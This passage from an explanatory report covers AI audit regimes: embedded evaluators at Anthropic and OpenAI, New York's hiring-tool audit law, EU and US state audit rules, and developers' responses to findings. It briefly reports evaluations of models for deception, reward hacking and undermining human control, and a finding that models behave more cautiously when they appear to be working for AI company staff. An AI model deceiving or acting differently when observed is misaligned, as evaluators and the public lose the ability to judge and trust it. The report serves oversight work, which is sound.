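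A researcher who tests a résumé screener with hundreds of invented résumés may be breaking its terms of use, even if the results are useful. A legal "safe harbour" would address this by promising researchers and journalists that they won't be sued or lose their accounts for good-faith testing. Brundage and colleagues would protect only those who follow established good practice, which would exclude anyone who steals applicants' data in the name of research.

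### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators "employee-like access". He promised that Anthropic would do so whether or not its competitors followed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then made a similar promise.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced that METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, had begun this work and would publish its results. Anthropic thinks evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. It is also working with Accenture and SecureBio.

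On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Its protocols include conflict disclosures, cooling-off periods and a way to resolve disputes. The assessors have published their own accounts of the terms, including Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

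| Term | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six people, with ongoing access | Staff whom OpenAI approves, for six weeks from early December | Six people, for four months |
| Scope | The risks of Anthropic's models and its safety practices | OpenAI's own tests for faults such as deception and reward hacking | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether anyone would notice |
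| Access | Company equipment, workspace and internal tools | A few models, their written reasoning, and selected tests and records | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers |
| Redaction | Anthropic may remove non-public information | OpenAI may request the removal of non-public information | OpenAI may request the removal of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
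| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Transluce controls the text, but can't publish results about internal-only models | Two reports, with limits on the use of conversations with staff |

The details about METR's staff and workspace come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and those about the veto come from Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

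OpenAI does not pay Transluce and covers only its computing, equipment and workspace. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot and will publish which requests OpenAI granted or refused. It can take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the committee will also receive the unredacted findings. Even so, Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

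The limit on publishing what staff say could matter a great deal. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo Research's explanation that it can publish what an employee says only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research establishes it independently. If an engineer mentions that a monitoring tool was off for a week and the logs don't show it, Apollo Research can't report this without OpenAI's agreement, though it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

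METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Goodfire will analyse models' internals mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work than independent assessment, and that seems right. Helping a company debug its training is useful, but it doesn't give the public an outside judgement of the result.

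### What METR's first reports show

METR did earlier work for Anthropic under older terms. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) saw only the company's internal risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or removed any part of it, but removed nothing.

Under the new terms, Anthropic gave METR far more information for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on them,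 and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

The reason for the redactions is plausible, since details of how to speed up AI research could accelerate the race that worries many evaluators. But readers have to trust METR's interpretation of evidence they can't see, which is the kind of judgement Cotra warns about. METR notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

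METR partly disagreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of July 15 was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold. This is some evidence that METR can contradict Anthropic in public, but it doesn't show what would happen if METR concluded that the risk was high.

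### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, the White House released an accord in which AI companies promised to monitor risks, set up internal controls and bring in outside auditors or evaluators. Six companies have signed it: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The original text had no deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that the White House published these in early December:

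- **By December 31, 2026:** form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- **By January 31, 2027:** have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The commitments are voluntary, and there is no deadline for completing an audit. A company could therefore keep its promise about auditors by signing a contract on the last day of the year, even if no audit has been completed.

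The accord also doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, according to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*. A company could hire a firm that helped design its safety controls and still meet the same commitment as one that hired complete outsiders. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts and independent review of auditors' work. She runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, so stricter rules could bring her firm business. Her criticism of the accord is still correct, and readers can check it against the commitments. Her preference for accreditation deserves more scepticism, given what happened in Gujarat.

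### Objections to embedded evaluators

Several critics think evaluators who work inside a company will lose their independence. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law, who calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge, expects auditors to befriend employees at staff drinks and then find it hard to criticise them. Both have a professional stake in the question, since Edwards directs a consultancy and Chiodo says he has audited about 30 AI companies.

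But Chiodo also argues that auditors need access to people more than to documents, because nobody can make sense of a million files without help. Auditors who question staff every day will get to know them, but a company could limit the closeness by rotating its evaluators every year and having someone who has never worked on-site review their conclusions. The Gujarat result is somewhat encouraging, because audit firms became more honest when their incentives changed. However, those auditors spent about three days a year at each plant, so the result may not hold for evaluators who spend months in the same office.

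Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of these companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor, which is the difference that matters most to Gyges. METR has published a disagreement with Anthropic, which answers part of the worry about independence, but only a law or a binding contract could give METR the authority it lacks.

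Chiodo and Edwards also distrust the right to redact. Amodei has said that Anthropic may remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable. Edwards replies that redaction decisions will be political and commercial. A neutral person who could see the full text and settle disputes would be a better safeguard than the company's promise. Transluce's right to go to the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee is a step towards this, although the committee belongs to the organisation being assessed.

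An evaluator who counts missing evidence against a company gives it a reason to disclose more, but may also lose credibility. According to Buck, a project called AI Lab Watch once gave Google a poor security score because the company disclosed little about its security, and some Google DeepMind employees then found the ratings less credible. An evaluator can avoid this by reporting "no evidence" separately from "evidence of a fault".

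NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's pilot appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Altman promised. Mowshowitz agrees, but he praises the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI acted voluntarily. Transluce calls its pilot a first step and expects to follow it in early 2027 with a fuller assessment and broader access. Whether OpenAI grants that access will be a better test of its promise than the pilot.

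A model may also behave differently for an auditor. Krywko reports that Transluce gave models the same tasks but varied who they appeared to be working for. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when they appeared to be working for employees of AI companies. An evaluator who uses an employee's account could therefore see slightly better behaviour than the public does, and should repeat some tests from an ordinary account.

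In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (September 2026), the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, raises the broader concern that a badly designed system of outside assessment could overlook the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. For example, a company might answer a discrimination lawsuit by citing an audit that covered only cybersecurity. Desai's proposal that every report state its scope and limits would help, but it would not make anyone audit the neglected harms, so someone other than the company has to choose at least part of the scope.

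### Auditors for the résumé screener

The screener's integrator can't afford six resident evaluators, but the market for hiring software may be large enough to support much of the Gujarat reform. Suppose 20 vendors each pay $50,000 a year into a fund run by an association of employers. The association keeps a list of six qualified firms and randomly assigns one to each vendor. At $40,000 per audit, the 20 audits cost $800,000. Rechecking four of them, chosen at random, costs another $160,000, which leaves $40,000 for administration.

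The integrator's own staff would still test every new version before launch, because nobody else could do it quickly enough. The integrator would also promise not to sue or block researchers and journalists who submit a reasonable number of invented résumés. Rejected applicants would send complaints to both the integrator and the association, so that the association could spot a pattern across several vendors.

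The association has no legal power, so its members would have to agree to stop using a product if a critical finding remained open after its deadline. Some employers might resist, especially if the product saved them a lot of work. Employers also want cheap and fast hiring, which is not always what applicants need, so applicants' representatives should have seats on the committee that sets the tests. A new vendor with ten customers could not pay $50,000, so the fund would have to charge according to revenue or the scheme would protect the largest firms from competition.

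## What required audits have produced, and whether audits change products

A government can make audits compulsory, whereas an employers' association can only persuade its members to act on them. New York City was the first to require audits of commercial hiring software, through Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023. Researchers have studied the results of this law more closely than those of most later audit laws.

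### New York City's Local Law 144

The law covers "automated employment decision tools", which employers use to screen candidates for jobs or promotions in the city. An employer that uses one must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results on its website, and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

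The employer decides whether its tool is covered. As DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains, the city's rules cover a tool if the employer does any of the following:

- relies only on the tool's output
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, such as a person's judgement

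Two employers that buy the same résumé screener can therefore have different duties. The law applies to an employer that rejects everyone who scores below 70 without reading their applications, but one that gives the score the same weight as a recruiter's opinion could reasonably conclude that the law doesn't apply to it.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students act as job seekers and check 391 employers for audit reports and notices to candidates. They found reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%). A missing report doesn't prove a violation, because the employer may not use an automated hiring tool or may have decided that its tool falls outside the rules. It may also have completed an audit and chosen not to publish it. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance", and it kept them from measuring how many employers had broken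 the law.

An employer with a bad audit result has a reason not to publish it. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, and Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year. A published impact ratio of 0.6 could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination, which might cost the employer much more.

### What the New York audits contain

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every report they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. Six researchers spent hundreds of hours on the work because the city had no central collection and employers posted reports in different places and formats. Some employers replaced an old report with a new one at the same web address. The researchers found 44 reports covering 116 audits, but found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies.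 They could match only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 with a report for 2024.

| Feature of the audit | Share of the 116 audits |
|---|---|
| No identifiable date when the employer first used the tool, which the law requires | 86% |
| Unknown race or sex for some applicants | 83% |
| No identifiable job | 62% |
| At least one impact ratio above 1 | 54% |
| At least one impact ratio below 0.8 | 53% |

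An impact ratio above 1 should be impossible, because the law requires auditors to compare every group with the one that does best. Auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison, so this simple formula produced inconsistent results.

Each audit contains many ratios, so a large share of audits can have at least one below 0.8 even though nearly all the ratios Wright and colleagues collected were above that level. If 4% of ratios are below 0.8 and an audit reports 18 independent ones, the chance that at least one is below 0.8 is 1 − 0.96¹⁸, or about 52%. Real ratios are not independent. Those for small groups can also be low by chance, so the 53% of audits with a ratio below 0.8 doesn't mean that half the tools discriminate. None of the low ratios came from a comparison by sex alone.

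The law also lets an employer rely on data from other companies. Gerchick and colleagues thought the reports that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted on HireVue tools likely included results from the same analyses. Pooled data can hide a problem at one employer, and a reader usually couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the report.

An auditor may use "test data" if there is not enough real data for a statistically significant audit. About 16% of the reports did so. In at least one, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator, and in another, every group had the same selection rate, so neither result is evidence of how the tool treats real people.

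For tools that give scores, auditors must report the share of each group that scores above the median, whatever cut-off the employer uses. Suppose the screener scores 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, and the median score is 58:

| Threshold | Group A above it | Group B above it | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The median, 58 | 52% | 48% | 0.92 |
| The employer's cut-off, 70 | 20% | 12% | 0.60 |

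If the auditor treated the screener as a scoring tool, the published ratio would be 0.92, even though group B applicants were much less likely to reach a recruiter.

The required figures also leave out age, disability and pregnancy. According to research that Gerchick and colleagues cite, industry lobbying influenced both this narrow focus and the definition of a covered tool. Auditors may also omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which often excludes Native American and Pacific Islander applicants.

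### How missing data can change the result

Many applicants don't state their race or sex, and the auditor leaves them out of the calculation. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If *s* people passed out of *n* known applicants in a group, and *x* applicants have no recorded group, the group's true selection rate must lie between

*s* ÷ (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*n* + *x*)

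if all the unknown applicants belong to that group. The lower figure assumes that they all failed, and the higher one that they all passed.

Suppose the screener passes 200 of the 500 applicants known to be in group A and 108 of the 300 known to be in group B. The rates are 40% and 36%, so the impact ratio is 0.90. Another 150 applicants did not state their group. If all of them belong to group B and failed, that group's rate falls to 108 ÷ 450 = 24%, and the ratio falls to 0.60. If all of them belong to group B and passed, its rate rises to 258 ÷ 450 = 57%, and the ratio rises to 1.43.

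In the audits that disclosed how much data was missing, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 under the most unfavourable assumption, that all the applicants whose group was unknown belonged to the same group. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that this is unlikely. When they instead assumed that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%. These calculations show how uncertain the ratios are, but they don't show how many tools are unfair.

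### Enforcement in New York

The State Comptroller, who audits government agencies in New York, reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper, the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. These are potential problems rather than companies found to have broken the law, but the gap is too large to be explained by small differences of interpretation.

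The department relied mainly on complaints, and many complaints never reached it. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 helpline, 75% went to the wrong place. Candidates are also poorly placed to complain because they rarely know how much weight an employer gives a score. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office about possible violations. It agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, interviews and demonstrations of the tools.

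New York City has since ordered a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees (New York City Council, *Local Law No. 25*, 2026). In Illinois, an amendment to the state's Human Rights Act, in effect since January 1, 2026, forbids the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and requires notice (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). The amendment addresses unequal outcomes directly, whereas New York's audit law only requires employers to measure them.

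The New York audits cannot show whether the law has reduced discrimination, because researchers have no comparable figures from before 2023 and the employers that publish audits may differ from those that don't. The law has produced some useful information, but weak rules and weak enforcement reinforced each other. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public collection of reports, a standard format and a ban on overwriting old reports. These changes would be cheap, but a city would still need inspectors to find employers that publish nothing.

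### The European Union's platform audits

The EU's Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 37 requires the companies that run them to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the company meets its duties under the Act, including its duty to assess the risks that its recommendation algorithms and other systems create.

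Article 37 has more safeguards than the New York law. An auditor must not have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must agree not to sell it any for 12 months after. The fee can't depend on the result, and the same auditor can't serve for more than ten years in a row. But the company still chooses and pays the auditor, as the factories did in Gujarat before the experiment there.

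The auditor's opinion is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Unless it is positive, the auditor must recommend specific changes and a timetable. The company then has one month to adopt a report on how it will carry them out. It can reject a recommendation, but it must explain why and describe what it will do instead. Companies must publish both the audit report and their own report, though they can remove confidential information from the public versions.

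The first audit reports came out in late 2024. Meta hired the accounting firm EY, X hired FTI Consulting, and Wikipedia's operator hired Holistic AI, one of the most common auditors in New York. The companies' duty to reply to the auditors' recommendations is valuable because readers can compare each recommendation with the company's answer and check a year later whether anything changed.

Enforcement is also hard to attribute to the audits. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for breaches that included the design of its verification badge and shortcomings in its advertising archive. But the Commission had announced its preliminary findings in July 2024, before X's first audit report appeared. The fine is evidence that a regulator with its own investigators can act, but it doesn't show that an audit caused the Commission to act.

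### What the EU AI Act will require

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" AI, which includes software that screens job applicants. The company that provides such a system must manage its risks, control the quality of its data, keep technical documents and logs, enable human oversight, and meet standards of accuracy and security. Before selling the system, the company must complete a "conformity assessment" to show that the system meets these requirements, and it must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification.

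For most of the high-risk uses on the Act's list, including hiring, education and credit scoring, the provider carries out this assessment itself. It checks its own quality management and technical documents, then signs a declaration. The rules are stricter in two areas:

- **Biometric systems:** The provider of a system such as remote face recognition can assess itself only if it has applied recognised standards or specifications. Otherwise it needs an outside assessor, called a notified body.
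- **Regulated products:** AI that is part of a product such as a medical device goes through the existing assessment for that product, which often involves a notified body.

The screener's integrator could therefore meet the Act's assessment duty with a first-party audit. That audit would be broader than the one New York requires, because it would cover data, oversight and security as well as selection rates. But no independent person would have to check it before the product went on sale, and applicants would have no published impact ratios.

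An amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed these duties until December 2, 2027, for the listed uses, such as hiring, and until August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products. There is no record yet of how well the assessments work.

### The American state laws of 2026

Three states passed laws about independent AI audits in 2026, but only Illinois requires a company to have one.

| Law | What it does | Main date |
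|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Requires a yearly independent audit of large frontier developers | Audits from January 1, 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Tells a state agency to set criteria for designating independent verification organisations | Criteria due by January 1, 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Creates a register of AI auditors and bars unregistered ones from certain audits | January 1, 2029 |
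| Virginia HB 797 | Orders a study of whether to create a framework for independent verification | Study due by November 1, 2026 |

Illinois went further than the earlier laws in California and New York, which impose transparency and reporting duties on large developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the audit duty to companies that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue, including affiliates. It does not cover a small company that buys such a model and builds it into a product.

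Each covered developer must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks, such as a model helping to create a biological weapon or escaping human control. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with this part of the law, including its duty to follow its own framework. The developer sets its own level of acceptable risk, as under the EU's code of practice, so a developer that chose a lax limit could still pass.

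The Illinois law gives the auditor access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit. The developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result. The developer still selects the auditor, and the law doesn't require anyone to recheck the auditor's work.

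Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can. The law also requires it to give copies to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, but these can be redacted too, so the officials who enforce the law may not see all the evidence. Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which are at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). Penalties this small are unlikely to deter companies with billions in revenue, so publicity may matter more.

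California's governor signed both of the state's laws on September 9, 2026. SB 813 doesn't require developers to have an audit. According to the text on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a court hearing a case about harm from AI must treat an audit that followed a recognised standard as relevant but not conclusive. Developers therefore have a reason to seek audits, since a good report may help them in court. But a weak standard could give a careless company a partial defence.

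AB 1405 regulates the auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor's report must describe the limits of the audit, including any material gaps in access or evidence. Auditors can't check their own work or assign anyone who held a responsible job in the audited area at the company during the previous 12 months. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after an audit. The final law bars them from taking one only while they are taking part in the audit.

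AB 1405 bars unregistered people from auditing the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. It defines an auditor as someone who works on behalf of another party. A journalist who tests a chatbot independently would not appear to need registration. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* (2026) describes the law too broadly, as a ban on any AI audit by an unregistered person.

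Virginia's law, in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026), directs a legislative commission to study whether a framework is feasible and what it would cost. The commission has to consider licensing only if it recommends a framework. The coalition also presents the law as a direction to recommend licensing, though the law requires no such recommendation.

Congress also has several proposals. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in 2025 by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would create a compulsory federal testing programme for advanced AI. The VET AI Act, from Senators John Hickenlooper and Shelley Moore Capito, would have a federal standards agency write voluntary guidelines for outside auditors. If a federal law created equivalent duties, including independent audits, Illinois could let developers follow that law instead of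 its own.

### Face analysis after Gender Shades

A required audit has little value if the company changes nothing. Some of the best evidence that audits can change AI products comes from a voluntary study by outsiders. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini repeated the Gender Shades test of products that guess a person's sex from a photograph. In August 2018 they retested the three original products with the same photographs and added products from Amazon and Kairos.

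| Company | In the first audit? | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2018 | Overall error rate, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |

All three companies in the first audit released new versions within seven months. Their largest improvements were for darker-skinned women, the group they had served worst in the audit. Amazon and Kairos still had error rates for that group within the range that the other three had in 2017.

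This pattern suggests that the audit caused at least part of the improvement. If better technology alone explained it, Amazon and Kairos should have benefited too. But nobody had tested their products on these photographs in 2017, so they may have improved from an even worse starting point. The companies in the first audit were also not chosen at random, and may have had larger research teams or already been planning an update.

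The companies could also have tuned their products to the test, since they knew which photographs the researchers had used. Testing with new photographs would have shown more clearly whether the products had improved in general. Even so, the size of the improvements, their timing and their concentration in one group make a real effect of the audit much more likely than coincidence.

The results also suggest that publicity has limited effect. Amazon and Kairos could read the published audit, yet their products still had large gaps months later. Companies seem to respond more when an audit names them, or when customers can compare them directly with a competitor. If a regulator audits only a few companies, the rest of the industry may not follow.

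Epic released its new sepsis model a year after researchers at Michigan published their critical study, but the study may not have prompted the update. To measure the effect of audits, a regulator could choose at random which products to audit first and compare them with the rest a year later. The Gujarat experiment used a similar approach with factories, so its evidence on the effect of audits is stronger than any available for AI.

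### How frontier developers respond to outside findings

For the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), Stephen Casper and colleagues collected 449 evaluation reports on frontier AI, published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports came from government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, and contained 1,120 distinct findings.

The researchers classified 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard under developers' own safety frameworks. Of those, 179 met their criteria for significant risk. They then looked for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A response counted only if the company had documented it publicly and explicitly linked it to the finding.

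The researchers found no such response to 154 of the 179 findings (86%). They documented some use in government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

These figures measure public responses rather than repairs. If an evaluator told the screener's integrator that hidden text could raise an applicant's score, the integrator might fix the fault without announcing it, and the Belfer Center would count that as no response. Companies have good reasons not to announce some repairs, especially if the details would help an attacker, so developers probably acted on more than 14% of the findings.

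The other 25 cases don't reliably measure the effect of evaluations either, because a company might credit an outside evaluator with a change its own staff had already planned. The study also has no comparison group of similar faults that outsiders didn't report, so it can't show how many faults the companies would have fixed anyway.

Even if a company repairs a fault, customers who can't find a response don't know whether the fault remains, and neither does the evaluator unless it repeats the test. Casper and colleagues conclude that formal rules for responses and follow-up, like those in food, transport and finance, could make companies respond more consistently. The EU's platform audits already include a duty to reply. For frontier developers, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests a voluntary version, in which the developer publishes the recommendations it accepts, the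 person responsible for each one and a timetable, and then reports on its progress.

Outsiders can't hold a company to an audit finding they can't read. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns that some agreements with evaluators contain an exit clause that lets the developer block publication of adverse findings. Such a clause may persuade more companies to take part, but if they block the worst reports, the published ones will make the industry look safer than it is.

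### Whether weak audits do more harm than good

A weak audit can lead people to trust a product more than the evidence justifies. Suppose 20 of 100 hiring products treat a group unfairly, and a weak audit passes 18 of them along with 76 of the 80 fair ones. Of the 94 products that pass, 18 are unfair, or 19%. The share among all 100 products was 20%, so an employer learns almost nothing from a pass. If a better audit passed only four of the unfair products and the same 76 fair ones, the share would fall to 4 out of 80, or 5%.

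Auditors and vendors in New York have made overconfident claims. One audit based entirely on test data marked every result green, for "clear". A vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", but the public version of the audit omitted the number of applicants in each group. Another auditor gave tools passing grades even when it lacked demographic data for most applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published case in which that auditor had failed a tool.

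It is less clear how many people such claims have misled, or whether they changed anyone's decisions. Some news outlets wrongly reported in 2023 that the law required companies to prove their software was free of bias. But neither of the New York studies measured whether employers or applicants trusted a tool more because it had been audited.

*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, a post on an internet forum, objects to outside evaluations of frontier AI in general. It argues that experts disagree enough about the risk of human extinction to justify caution, and that evaluations move the burden of proof away from AI companies. If evaluators must show that a model is dangerous before anyone intervenes, the company benefits from inconclusive tests. This is a serious problem with any rule that lets a company proceed unless an evaluation finds a danger. A law could avoid it by requiring the company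 to show that it meets a stated safety limit and an auditor to check the evidence. The objection is therefore stronger against the way governments and companies use evaluations than against evaluations themselves.

Audits such as Gender Shades and the Dutch court's review of government algorithms have also exposed faults that companies and governments had missed or had not fixed. Even New York's weak audits made ratios below 0.8 public. Gerchick and colleagues needed the published tables to show how much the missing data mattered.

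Publishing the figures seems to make the biggest difference. Outsiders can check and correct a weak audit if it includes its numbers, methods and gaps. If the public sees only the word "passed", the same audit could easily do more harm than good, because it discourages questions without answering them. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes that every evaluation produce a public statement with required sections on its boundary, overall result and limitations.

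For the screener in the missing-data example, an honest statement might read: "Among applicants who stated their group, the impact ratio was 0.90. The other 150 of the 950 applicants did not state theirs, so the true ratio could be as low as 0.60. We did not test for discrimination by age or disability." The integrator would find this harder to advertise than a simple pass, but an employer could use it to decide what to ask for before renewing the licence.
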